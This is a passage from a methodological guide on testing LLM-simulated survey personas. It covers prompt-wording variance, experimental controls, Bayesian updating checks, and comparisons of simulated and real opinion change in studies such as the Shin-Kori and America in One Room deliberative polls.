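A researcher who tries several prompts and reports the most favourable one will overstate the effect, even without meaning to. Suppose the simulated effect of a message varies across wordings with a standard deviation of 0.2 scale points. The largest of ten such effects will typically exceed their average by about 0.31 points, so a message with no effect could seem to work. Cummins recommends choosing the configurations before seeing the main result, ideally in a public preregistration, and reporting every result in a specification curve, a chart that orders the results from smallest to largest.

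This is a form of multiverse analysis, which repeats an analysis for every reasonable combination of choices. *IPMAN* (2026) recounts a dispute over a political science study with 3.6 billion combinations, which a critic accused of exaggerating uncertainty by including many that nobody could justify. Messing gives a simpler example from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, where wording explained 2.7% of the variance in the estimated score across four prompts. A fifth prompt left out the instruction to answer with a letter, which caused many responses to be cut off before the answer. Including it would have raised the figure to 70%. A tester should exclude such a prompt because it changes the task, and should write down the exclusion rule beforehand.

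Averaging over a fixed set of wordings can also hide important differences between them. In *Stimulus Plots* (2025), Simonsohn discusses an experiment with 20 pairs of stories about whether to reveal someone's secret. The average effect was clear, but only 11 of the 20 pairs showed a significant effect on their own. The largest effect came from a story about self-harm, where people may have wanted to help the person rather than expose a wrongdoing. Simonsohn argues that five to ten carefully chosen examples are often enough, and that their consistency matters more than their average. The lower end of that range is too few wordings if the tester also wants to run the permutation test. But the advice to show every result is sound, because a single odd wording may reveal a problem with the question.

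### A design for a fixed budget

Suppose the campaign can afford 1,200 answers per message and uses the same templates for both. Let the difference between the messages have a variance of 0.10 across personas, 0.02 across wordings, 0.10 for persona-by-wording effects and 0.20 for run-to-run noise, in squared points on the five-point scale. The formula from the start of this section gives these standard errors:

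| Personas | Wordings | Runs | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 1 | 1 | 0.143 |
| 200 | 6 | 1 | 0.064 |
| 80 | 15 | 1 | 0.053 |
| 20 | 60 | 1 | 0.075 |
| 20 | 6 | 10 | 0.097 |

For a fixed number of answers with one run per prompt, the best ratio of personas to wordings equals the ratio of their variances. Here that is 0.10 / 0.02, or 5 to 1, so 80 personas and 15 wordings are close to ideal. Repeating a prompt reduces only the last term of the formula, while adding a persona or wording also reduces other terms. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives a similar result, that one response per prompt gives the lowest variance if new prompts require no extra resources.

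Helm and Priebe recommend far more wordings than this. In their simulations, the best design generally had ten wordings for every persona. But they assume the message shifts every persona's log-odds by the same amount, so extra personas add little. If a message persuades renters but not business owners, a sample of a few personas could easily miss one group. Wordings also take more work than personas, because someone has to check that each one keeps the meaning.

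The campaign could proceed like this:

1. Write 15 to 20 templates that vary the question's phrasing, the format of the persona and the order of the options. Have two people who haven't seen any results remove those that change the meaning.
2. Run a pilot with about 30 personas, six templates and two runs per prompt, and estimate the four variances. Six templates give only a rough estimate of the wording variance, so it is safer to plan for a larger one.
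3. Choose the numbers of personas and templates from the pilot, with at least six templates and preferably ten or more. Draw the personas from a real survey.
4. Write down the final templates, the model version, the settings and the rule for unusable answers. Then run every persona with every template and both messages, once each.
5. Calculate one difference per template, show them all, and apply the permutation test to their average.

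A pilot may show that another factor adds more variance than wording does. In Messing's analysis of a safety benchmark where three models judged other models' answers, prompt wording accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance and the choice of judge for 44%. If the campaign's pilot shows a similarly small wording effect, the campaign can use fewer templates and more personas.

If the budget allows, the campaign should also repeat the whole procedure with a second model, because averaging over wordings can't remove a difference between models. In Helm and Priebe's survey, the same personas preferred sneakers with Mistral's 8-billion-parameter model and boots with Qwen's model of the same size.

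## Adding an argument and running the controls

A new argument, unlike a rewording, should change a simulated opinion. The test is short, but an answer can change after an argument for several reasons unrelated to it, and ruling these out takes most of the work.

### Building the test

For the Ohio woman, the test has four steps:

1. Record her position by asking the minimum-wage question with every template, without an argument.
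2. Write an argument that makes a single claim, such as the earlier one about food assistance.
3. Start a new conversation with the same persona, templates and settings, and insert the argument before the question.
4. Subtract the first mean from the second. In the earlier example, the shift was +0.50.

The new conversation matters because a model that can see its earlier answer may simply repeat it. In *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025) studied discussions between pairs of simulated people. They asked each one for its opinion after every round, but kept these questions and answers out of its memory so that measuring the opinion couldn't change it.

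The prompt also has to specify how the woman came across the argument, because otherwise it mixes the argument's persuasive effect with evidence of what she already believes. If she posted the argument online herself, a model should predict more support even if arguments never persuade anyone, since her post suggests what she already believes. If a survey showed it to everyone, only its persuasive effect should change the prediction.

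Some personas start in favour of the increase and need an argument against it. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, put everyone on the same scale by multiplying the shift by a sign:

shift towards the argument = (position after − position before) × s

Here s is +1 for an argument in favour of the proposal and −1 for an argument against it. A persona that moves from 4.0 to 3.6 after an argument against the increase therefore scores +0.4.

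### Checks that need no human data

Even without knowing how far real people would move, a tester can check whether the shifts make sense. Arguments in favour should raise support on average. A single persona may occasionally move against the argument it was given, but people rarely do this, so it should be rare in a simulation too.

An opposing argument should then produce the opposite shift. Suppose support rises by 0.50 after an argument for the increase and by 0.20 after an equally strong argument against it. The effect of what the arguments claim is 0.15 (half the difference), and the other 0.35 (half the sum) is a drift towards support that happens whichever argument the woman reads. A tester who tried only the first argument would count the whole 0.50 as persuasion.

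Moore and colleagues ran a version of this check on 27 debate claims. They started a simulated person near one end of a 0-to-1 belief scale and had GPT-5 argue for the other side over four turns. They then repeated the test with the starting belief and GPT-5's side reversed. In one case, the simulated belief that felons should regain the vote rose from 0.01 to 0.93 when GPT-5 argued in favour, but stayed at 0.99 when GPT-5 argued against. The average gap between the two directions was 0.154 for an ordinary prompted model, 0.236 when the prompt also described related beliefs, and 0.077 for a simulator that stores its beliefs in a Bayesian network (a set of linked probabilities) and updates them by fixed rules. Real people may also be easier to persuade in one direction, so the right gap isn't necessarily zero, but moving from near-certain opposition to near-certain support in four turns is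 implausible for anyone.

Stronger arguments should also move people more than weak ones. To test an extreme case, Moore and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with a script that only repeated that the claim was true, or that it was false. The script moved the ordinary prompted model 0.076 further on average than GPT-5's arguments did. On a claim about internet censorship, GPT-5 moved the simulated belief by 0.003 and the script moved it by 0.89. Only the Bayesian network moved less in response to the script than to GPT-5's arguments.

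They tried the script only on simulated people, so the check assumes that bare repetition wouldn't persuade real people. That assumption seems safe for a four-turn conversation. When they ranked the script and five leading models by how persuasive they were, the script came second with the ordinary simulator, first with the simulator with extra beliefs in its prompt, and last with the Bayesian network. A campaign that chose its messages with either of the first two simulators could wrongly conclude that it needs no arguments.

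The comparison works best on personas who clearly start out opposed to the argument. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) tested how easily one model can talk another out of its opinions. When the target had no opinion, the strongest and weakest persuaders' success rates differed by only 6.3 percentage points. The persuader's strength mattered more when the target already held a position.

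Finally, the argument should not change answers to unrelated questions. The tester can ask the Ohio woman about abortion with and without the argument about food assistance. If her answer is more liberal with the argument, the model has probably treated it as a sign of her politics. Questions about food stamps are a poor choice for this check because the argument could reasonably change the answers.

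It also helps to ask the main question in negated form, as Brockers and colleagues did with all their statements. If support for raising the wage goes up by 0.50, agreement that it should not be raised ought to fall by 0.50. If it falls by only 0.30, the opinion has shifted by 0.40, the average of the two changes, and the remaining 0.10 is a greater readiness to agree with any statement.

### What coherent updating requires

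Some arguments present evidence for a factual claim, and for these Bayes' theorem says exactly how far a belief should move. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose the Ohio woman gives a 25% chance, or odds of 1 to 3, to the claim that a $15 minimum wage would reduce the need for food assistance. She then reads about a study whose result is twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Her odds become 2 to 3, which is a probability of 40%.

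Several of the earlier checks follow from this formula. Irrelevant text has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should change nothing. Equally strong evidence on the other side has a ratio of one half and brings her back to 25%. Hearing about the same study again should have no effect, because she has already counted it. The shift in percentage points also depends on the starting position. The study that moves her by 15 points would move someone who starts at 90% by only about 5.

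Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested whether models follow the rule when judged by their own probabilities. In one example, the text says that the speaker's favourite author is either Jane Austen or William Shakespeare, and the evidence is that the speaker prefers reading "social observers". In separate runs, they measured three things: how probable the model finds each author, how probable it finds the evidence given each author, and how probable it finds each author given the evidence. They could then compare two quantities:

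expected update = log(likelihood ratio)

observed update = log(odds after) − log(odds before)

Their Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the two over 6,460 combinations of pairs, evidence and preceding text. It ranged from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 model to 0.74 for the largest Qwen 2.5 model they tested, and generally rose with model size. The observed update was in the right direction 64% to 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

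Every model updated too little. The slope of observed updates against expected updates would ideally be 1, but it ranged from about 0.30 to 0.48. At a slope of 0.48, the study would raise the Ohio woman's 25% to 32% instead of 40%. The coefficient alone can't detect this problem, because a model that always moved half as far as it should would still have a perfect correlation. Imran and colleagues tested only models of up to about 14 billion parameters that hadn't been trained to follow instructions, so the result may not carry over to the models that people now use for simulation. The under-updating was also related to how low a probability the models assigned to the evidence text, so it may partly reflect how the test measures belief.

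Bayes' theorem also implies that people shouldn't expect new evidence to raise or lower their beliefs on average. Before the Ohio woman reads the study, she might expect a favourable result with probability 0.60 if the claim is true and 0.30 if it is false. She then has a 37.5% chance of reading a favourable result, which would raise her belief to 40%, and a 62.5% chance of reading an unfavourable one, which would lower it to 16%. The average is 0.375 × 0.40 + 0.625 × 0.16, or 25%, the same as her starting belief. Statisticians call this the martingale property.

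He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned it into a test by fitting a line through many updates:

change in belief = M × starting belief + constant

If M is positive, beliefs that start high tend to rise relative to those that start low. He and colleagues call this entrenchment. They tracked models' beliefs as the models reasoned in writing about forecasts, paper reviews and questions from r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. M was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, instruction and topic. It averaged 0.10 on the forum's questions and 0.04 on forecasts. At 0.10, a belief that starts at 0.8 moves 0.06 further upwards per reasoning step than one that starts at 0.2.

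A tester who applies this score to personas needs to take two precautions. The first is to show arguments from both sides, since anyone can predict the direction of the change if all the arguments favour the increase. The second is to correct for noise, which pushes M below zero because a starting answer that is too high by chance tends to be followed by a lower one. If noise makes up 20% of the variance in starting answers, M will be −0.20 even when no belief has changed. The tester can solve this by asking for the starting position twice, then using one answer to calculate the change and the other as the starting belief.

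Bayes' theorem applies to beliefs about facts, and support for a policy depends only partly on such beliefs. Two people can agree about everything a $15 minimum wage would do and still disagree about whether to introduce it. Real people also violate Bayes' theorem, so perfectly coherent personas would not necessarily be realistic.

### The controls

Each control repeats the test with one ingredient removed or replaced. The shifts in the last column are invented for the Ohio woman.

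| Run | What changes | What it measures | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument | She reads the argument | Everything together | +0.50 |
| Re-ask | Nothing | Run-to-run noise | +0.02 |
| Paraphrase | The existing text says the same in other words | Sensitivity to wording | −0.04 |
| Irrelevant text | She reads an equally long passage about gardening | The effect of reading any text | +0.15 |
| Source label | The argument comes from an expert, a neighbour or nobody in particular | The effect of who is speaking | +0.30 to +0.60 |

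The best estimate of the argument's own effect is 0.35, the shift with the argument (0.50) minus the shift with irrelevant text (0.15). Subtracting the re-ask and paraphrase shifts as well would count noise and wording twice, because both also affect the run with irrelevant text. Those two controls show how large a shift can be when no argument has been added. The re-ask matters most when the tester counts changed answers.

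Irrelevant text can have a large effect on its own. For *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put short, unrelated stories in front of moral dilemmas and recorded how often models chose the action that followed moral rules. The stories were pleasant (a picnic), neutral (getting ready for work) or unpleasant (a foul smell). On easy dilemmas, unpleasant stories lowered the probability of the moral choice by up to about 30 percentage points compared with no story, but by up to about 10 compared with a neutral story. Without the neutral stories, a tester would have attributed far too much of the drop to unpleasantness. The largest drop was in Llama 3.2 3B, a small model that chose the moral action less often after every kind of story.

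These were the models' own moral choices, but the same models generate a persona's answers, so those could shift too. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help, and in two model families it made the effect larger. Since the tone of the stories also mattered, the gardening passage should match the argument in tone as well as length.

Experiments on people need the same control. In those by Moore and colleagues, a comparison group rated one claim, for example that social media make people stupid, while discussing a different one, for example that dogs are better than cats. The America in One Room test in the next section uses irrelevant briefings for the same purpose.

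Simulated discussions need one more control. Each persona reads what the others say and also writes its own statements, and either could change its answer. To separate the two effects, the tester reruns the discussion with the other speakers hidden, so that each persona sees only its own earlier statements.

### Rewritten Reddit conversations

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Revising Context, Shifting Simulated Stance*, ran an argument test on 1,821 Reddit conversations about the Claude, DeepSeek and Llama families of language models. In each conversation, they hid a user's last comment and had GPT-5.2 predict whether the user's stance towards the model under discussion was negative, neutral or positive. Another model then rewrote the last message from someone else as a paraphrase, a clearer explanation, a version with new supportive arguments, or a meme, and GPT-5.2 predicted the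 user's stance again.

Scoring the stances as −1, 0 and +1 gives the averages below. The last column gives the overall shift as a percentage of the average before the rewrite.

| | Claude | DeepSeek | Llama | All three | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average before the rewrite | 0.234 | 0.170 | 0.133 | 0.179 | – |
| Shift after a paraphrase | +0.002 | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.007 | −4.0% |
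| Shift after added arguments | +0.113 | +0.029 | +0.125 | +0.080 | +44.8% |
| Shift after a meme | +0.141 | +0.076 | +0.051 | +0.088 | +49.3% |

The percentages make the shifts look much larger than they are. A rise of 44.8% means that the average rose by 0.080 on a two-point scale, not that 44.8% of users changed their minds. In 100 conversations, that is a net gain of eight single steps towards support, such as eight users moving from neutral to positive. The percentages are also hard to compare. Added arguments had almost the same effect in conversations about Claude and Llama (0.113 and 0.125), but as percentages these shifts are 48.4% and 93.9%, because the starting average was lower for Llama.

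Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on 1,200 conversations about four other topics, and the problem is even clearer for one of them, the SpaceX share offering. The average stance started at −0.147 and rose by 0.093 after arguments were added. They report this as +63.6%, although the average user was still slightly opposed.

Reassuringly, the paraphrase had almost no average effect, the explanation had a modest one (+0.031), and new arguments had a larger one. The order was the same for the four extra topics, with average shifts of −0.003, +0.031 and +0.061. But individual predictions were less steady than the averages. When Zhang and colleagues regenerated the paraphrases with different prompts or temperatures, about 7% to 8% of the predicted stances changed.

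All the added arguments were supportive, so the study can't show whether opposing arguments would have lowered support. It also doesn't compare the longer messages with irrelevant text of the same length. Zhang and colleagues did include a good control for the memes, the same words on a plain white background. The pictures seem to have added little. On average, 23.1% of users who hadn't been positive moved towards support after the meme and 21.6% after the words alone, and for Llama the words alone had a larger effect.

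We can't tell whether the shifts are the right size, because nobody showed the rewritten messages to the real users. An average shift of 0.080 could be far too large if Reddit users rarely change their minds about software, or too small if they are easily swayed. The three simulators that Zhang and colleagues tried also gave different shifts, and there is no human data to help choose between them. In the conversations about Claude, added arguments moved the average by 0.079 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.113 with GPT-5.2 and 0.302 with Qwen 3.5 Plus.

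The study reports that the original predictions were 78% accurate, measured against a model's reading of the whole conversation, including the hidden comment. This shows that the simulator can usually predict what the user said next, which is useful, but it doesn't measure how well the simulator predicts the user's reaction to a different message.

### Discussion with the other speakers hidden

Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), at KAIST and Seoul National University, have run the fullest set of controls so far. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, they simulated 640 Korean citizens with six models and asked them eight policy questions from national surveys, each with two possible positions. They then placed the personas in rooms of six, three on each side, for three rounds of discussion. Every persona privately chose a position before the discussion and after each round.

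The personas matched the population poorly even before they spoke. With the main model, GPT-6-sol, the share choosing a position differed from the share in the real survey by 31 percentage points on average. When two demographic groups differed in the survey, the personas reproduced the direction of the difference in 49 of 110 comparisons, no better than chance.

The discussions looked lively. Over the three rounds, the personas responded to one another more and more, between 35% and 50% of them changed sides, and most ended up giving reasons for both positions. Jang and colleagues then reran the rooms as "sealed monologues", in which each persona saw only its own earlier statements. Every room started with three of its six personas holding the first position, and the table shows how many held it at the end in a GPT-6-sol room.

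| First position (against the alternative) | Discussion | Monologue |
|---|---|---|
| Environment before growth | 5.70 | 5.70 |
| Penalties before voluntary efforts | 2.50 | 1.95 |
| Climate adaptation before energy transition | 5.95 | 6.00 |
| Renewables before recycling technology | 1.50 | 1.45 |
| Childcare services before curriculum | 5.55 | 5.80 |
| Tax benefits before cash support | 0.05 | 0.05 |
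| Easier housing loans before housing quotas | 5.70 | 5.55 |

Hiding the other speakers hardly changed where the rooms ended. In five of the six models, the average difference was less than half a person per room. The exception was Qwen 3.8 Flash, where it was probably between 0.2 and 0.7 of a person.

Most of the movement seems to be a return to the model's usual answer. In the initial survey, 90% of the GPT-6-sol personas put the environment before growth, so a balanced room of six had to include three who did not. By the end, nearly all of these personas had switched to the survey's majority view. If all three switch, the room's rate of opinion change is 50%, even though no persona has heard a new argument. Even rooms that began unanimous usually ended near the same point as the balanced ones.

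The rooms became lopsided only after the personas wrote their own statements, so noise alone does not explain the imbalance. When Jang and colleagues simply asked the question again, 16% of GPT-6-sol's answers changed (5% to 30% across the models), even at temperature 0, but the rooms stayed close to an even split.

The other speakers appear to have had some effect. Compared room by room, a discussion and a monologue differed by 0.32 persons more than two runs of the same monologue did. The effect was largest on the question about penalties, the only one on which the personas were fairly evenly divided at the start. Other speakers apparently pushed some rooms one way and some the other, so the average does not show their effect.

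Telling the personas which side they had chosen almost eliminated the movement. The prompt in the discussions above never did this. When Jang and colleagues added a line to the first round stating the side that the persona supports, the share of GPT-6-sol personas who changed sides fell from 48% to 0%. In the other five models, it fell from 40–49% to 1–15%. Having the persona argue for its side in an opening statement worked about equally well. When the researchers removed the persona's own statements from the text it saw before the private question, much of the movement came back, though only 14% of GPT-6-sol personas switched.

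A researcher can therefore make the same simulated public look open-minded or stubborn by leaving out or adding a single line. Reading the transcripts would not reveal the difference. When two other models scored the discussions for quality, those in which nobody changed sides did at least as well as those in which people did on justification, respect and responding to others.

### The same argument under four labels

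Jang and colleagues also tested source labels, with personas based on participants in a real poll about nuclear power. They gave each persona an argument against its current position. They kept the text the same but labeled it as the persona's own last statement, as an expert's or as another participant's, or left it unlabeled. The table shows the share of personas that switched sides.

| Model | Own statement | No label | Expert | Another participant |
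|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-sol | 93% | 75% | 34% | 18% |
| GPT-6-luna | 92% | 91% | 76% | 57% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 91% | 43% | 42% | 20% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 83% | 37% | 22% | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 81% | 36% | 15% | 19% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 85% | 42% | 16% | 11% |

A prompt that attributes the opposing argument to the persona itself implies that the persona has already changed its mind, so the high figures in the second column (81% to 93%) reflect consistency with the prompt rather than persuasion. Some models may have interpreted the unlabeled argument the same way.

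The last two columns are the better test of who can persuade a simulated person. Other participants were the least persuasive source in five of the six models, which is a serious problem for simulated discussions, where every argument comes from another participant. The low figures for experts may be realistic, odd as they look. Moore and colleagues found that real people moved slightly less when messages relied more on authority, though this was only a correlation. Because the labels matter so much, a tester should choose one in advance that matches the situation of interest and use it for every argument.

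### The Shin-Kori poll

In 2017, South Korea held a deliberative poll on whether to resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The organisers surveyed the panel before it received any information, after presentations and study materials, and after a three-day session. Among panel members who chose a side, 57.0% wanted to resume construction at first, 59.3% after the materials and 59.2% at the end.

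Jang and colleagues built 498 personas from records of the first survey, using each respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The personas answered the question, read a short summary of each side's case, answered again, and then held three rounds of discussion in groups of six. The table shows the percentage in favour of resuming among those who chose a side.

| | At first | After information | After discussion | After monologue |
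|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 |

Only Claude Haiku started within the margin of error of the real panel. The information raised support slightly among real people but lowered it in five of the six models, by as much as 28 points. After the discussion, a majority of personas in every model favored halting construction, the opposite of the real result. The models did better at ranking groups. When two groups of real respondents differed by more than five points at the start, the personas put them in the right order in 17 to 21 of 21 comparisons.

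The panel's percentages look steady because they leave out the undecided, who fell from 35.8% of the panel to 3.3%. As a share of everyone, support for resuming rose from about 37% to 57%, and support for halting from about 28% to 39%. The real people who made up their minds divided in roughly the same proportions as those who had already decided. When the personas could stay undecided, between 11% and 67% did so at first, depending on the model.

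Telling each persona its respondent's real first answer brought the final figures to between 43% and 54%, closer to the panel's. This is a weak success because most personas took the side the prompt gave them, which came from the real data.

The models might also have remembered the poll, and all six could say that the real panel had recommended resuming construction. This knowledge evidently didn't pull the personas towards the real result. To check, Jang and colleagues gave the reactors a fictional name and removed the date. No model came more than two points closer to the panel, and three moved further away. But the new name had a large effect of its own. GPT-6-luna's support for resuming, measured before the personas had read any arguments, fell from 69.5% to 43.2%. Part of this drop may be legitimate, because people can have opinions about a particular plant, but the drop is about as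 large as the biggest effect of the information.

The comparison is a little unfair to the models. The real participants spent three days with experts and moderators and had time for questions, while the personas read two summaries of about 340 Korean characters each and exchanged a few sentences. Different materials could easily have changed real people's opinions differently. The organisers also released individual records only for the first survey, so Jang and colleagues could compare totals at each stage but not who changed sides. These limits make it hard to say how much of the error after the information stage comes from the models. They don't affect the first column, which covers answers given before the personas or the panel had read anything. Five of the six models were already wrong by 10 points or more at that stage.

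## Comparing simulated opinion change with real opinion change

A simulated opinion shift can pass every check that needs no human data and still be much larger or smaller than the real one. To measure the gap, a tester has to give people and a model the same text and compare their shifts, preferably person by person. The published records of the Shin-Kori poll did not allow a person-by-person comparison. Three experiments from 2026 come closer to this kind of test. Much of the difference in their results seems to come from how much information the prompt includes about each person's starting position.

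### When the prompt includes the starting position

For *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 UK adults about universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs. On each topic, participants rated a statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), read three comments from r/changemyview, and rated the statement again. A random half saw a negated version of the statement.

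Six models then predicted each person's second answer. The prompt contained the person's real first answer, familiarity with the topic, demographics and personality scores, followed by the same three comments. The table compares the predictions with the 1,173 real answers. The mean difference is the average of the human answer minus the simulated one, and the mean absolute error is the average size of that difference, ignoring its sign.

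| Model | Mean difference | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.02 | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.06 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | +0.07 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3 32B | +0.06 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5 Mini | +0.01 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.12 | 0.90 |

GPT-5 Mini had the second-largest error but the smallest mean difference, because its errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Only Llama's mean difference was statistically significant after a correction for testing six models. The non-significant results for the other five are weak evidence in their favour, since Pohl and colleagues found larger differences within single topics that disappeared in the overall average.

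The models changed their answers more often than people did, but their changes were usually smaller. The invented figures below show how both can be true. In them, the standard deviation for people is 0.87, the same as in the real data.

| Size of shift | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 62% | 20% | 14% | 4% | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Model | 40% | 56% | 4% | 0% | 0.64 | 0.56 |

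As in this example, the average size of the models' real shifts was slightly larger than people's. The paper's main comparison doesn't include a model that repeats each person's first answer as a benchmark. Such a model's average error in predicting the second answer would equal the average size of the human shift. If the human shift averaged 0.60, repeating the first answer would beat all six models. Without this benchmark, it is hard to say whether the comments helped the models predict anything.

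Most of the models also gave too many neutral answers and too few strong ones. The negated statements revealed a failure of invariance, because the simulated opinion change depended heavily on the wording. The comments lowered real participants' support for basic income by similar amounts under both wordings, 0.43 points when the statement was in favour of it and 0.36 when the statement was against. With Gemini 3 Flash, support fell by 0.54 and 0.05 points respectively.

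Participants also ranked the three comments by how convincing they found them. The models' rankings were unrelated to theirs, with an average Kendall's tau between −0.04 and 0.02. Participants disagreed about the comments, so even an excellent predictor might not have scored very high. But the models tended to favour the same comments whichever persona they played, so they simulated too little of this disagreement.

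Pohl and colleagues then withheld the real first answers and had the models guess them from the other information. All six models got the distribution of these answers wrong, again with too few strong opinions. When the models predicted second answers from these guesses, the averages differed significantly from the human ones in every case. Removing the demographics and personality scores had no consistent effect on the mean difference in the three models tested this way. Someone who wants to predict the Ohio woman's reaction to an argument should therefore find out what she thinks now before collecting more facts about her.

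This is a problem for simulations that run over several rounds, because each round starts from the opinions the model produced in the previous one. Pohl and colleagues call the likely result simulation drift. They tested only one round, so the drift is a reasonable prediction rather than a finding.

### Which replies change minds

On r/changemyview, the author of a post can award a delta to a reply that changed the author's view. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used these awards to collect 3,016 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one earned a delta. Eight models each played the post's author, read one reply at a time, and judged whether it had changed "their" view. The prompt included the full post, which gave a detailed account of the author's starting position, but no other facts about the author.

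Exactly half of the replies earned a delta, so a model that guesses will be right 50% of the time, however often it answers yes. GPT-5.5 did best, matching the real outcome 58.9% of the time. Its Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for guessing) was (0.589 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.178. GPT-4o mini did worst, with about 54% and a kappa of 0.079.

The two models made similar numbers of errors, but of different kinds. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted 75% of the replies that had failed and rejected only 16% of those that had succeeded, while GLM-4.7 accepted 27% of the failures and rejected 62% of the successes. A public simulated with Gemini would therefore be very easy to persuade, and one simulated with GLM would be stubborn. Neither model was much better than chance at identifying the replies that worked.

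Some simulated opinion changes that look like errors because no delta was awarded may be correct. A delta is good evidence that a reply changed someone's mind, but a missing delta is weaker evidence that it didn't. The post's author may not have read the reply, may already have been persuaded by another one, may have changed their mind only after a longer exchange, or may have conceded part of the point without awarding a delta.

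To see how much this matters, suppose that a share f of the unrewarded replies really did persuade the author. A perfect judge would accept them, and each would count as an error. This limits kappa to 1 − f. If an imperfect model treats these hidden successes like the rewarded ones, the noise shrinks its score in the same proportion:

measured kappa = (1 − f) × kappa on an equally balanced set with correct labels

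If f, the share of unrewarded replies that actually worked, is 20%, the highest possible kappa is 0.80, and GPT-5.5's corrected score is 0.178 / 0.80, or 0.22. If f were 50%, the corrected score would still be only 0.36. Noisy labels can therefore explain only part of the poor result.

Part of the explanation may also be that the task is very hard. Two people could write almost the same post and find different replies convincing, and nothing in the prompt would distinguish them. No human readers attempted the same task, so there is no human benchmark. Still, the models agreed with one another more than with the real authors (kappas from 0.19 to 0.55), and they seem to make some of the same errors in predicting what persuades people.

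The next table shows which features of posts and replies were associated with persuasion. An odds ratio above 1 means a reply was more likely to persuade when the feature was stronger, and a ratio below 1 means it was less likely to.

| Feature | Real authors | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Longer reply | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| Reply contains links | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Reply shares fewer words with the post | 1.15 | 0.91 |
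| Reply uses more definite words, such as "certainly" | 1.07 | 1.01* |
| Reply uses "we" and "our" more | 1.03* | 0.90 |
| Post uses "I" and "my" more | 0.99* | 1.16 |
| Longer post | 0.95 | 0.83 |

\* Not statistically significant.

Reply length was the strongest predictor of opinion change in both people and simulations. Replies that introduced new vocabulary were more likely to change people's opinions but less likely to change simulated ones. A campaign that used these models to choose its messages might therefore pick ones that repeat the audience's own words when new material would have worked better. These are only correlations, though, and new ideas made no detectable difference in the deliberative polls described earlier.

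Chen, Chen and Li also report that purely emotional appeals persuaded 42% of real authors but only 24% of simulated ones. This gap is uncertain because only about 1% of the replies, or roughly 60, relied on emotion alone. The type of claim mattered less, as agreement was about equally poor for claims about facts, values and policies.

In a second version of the test, the models acted as outside observers and predicted whether the reply had changed the author's view. All eight predicted fewer changes of mind than when they played the author. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite predicted a change for 80% of replies as the author and 20% as an observer, but its overall error rate barely changed, from 45.6% to 46.8%. Real forum users reject most replies, so the observer version may give a more realistic overall rate of persuasion on the forum, even though it is no better at identifying the replies that succeed.

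### When the model has to supply the starting position

In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) used data from America in One Room, a 2019 deliberative poll. They built 526 personas from participants' party and 12 other attributes, such as age, income and state. Each persona answered questions on a scale from 0 to 10, once without materials and once after a balanced policy briefing. The prompt never included the real participant's first answer or the persona's own first answer.

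GPT-5.1 answered all 72 questions for every persona. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 20 for every persona, and the other three models answered 20 for 100 personas. The main results concern five statements about "those people", meaning supporters of the other party. A negative shift is meant to indicate less hostility. In a control condition, two of the models received Wikipedia articles on subjects such as pasta, gardening and chess instead of the policy briefing.

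| | Shift with policy briefing | Shift with irrelevant briefing | Added by the policy text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real participants | −0.21 | – | – |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 | −0.75 | +1.25 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 | −0.75 | −0.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 | – | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 | – | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 | – | – |

Wali and Tayyab classify GPT-5.1's result as a reversal because its personas became more hostile while people became less hostile. They classify the results for Gemini, Claude and Llama as overshoot, because those models' personas shifted five to seven times as much as people did, and the result for DeepSeek as rigidity.

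The overshoot is probably much smaller than this, because the human average contains a mistake. Four of the five statements are hostile, but the fifth is that the other side has good reasons. A higher score on the fifth means less hostility, so its sign has to be reversed before averaging. The published figures don't include this reversal.

| Statement | Real participants | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
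|---|---|---|---|
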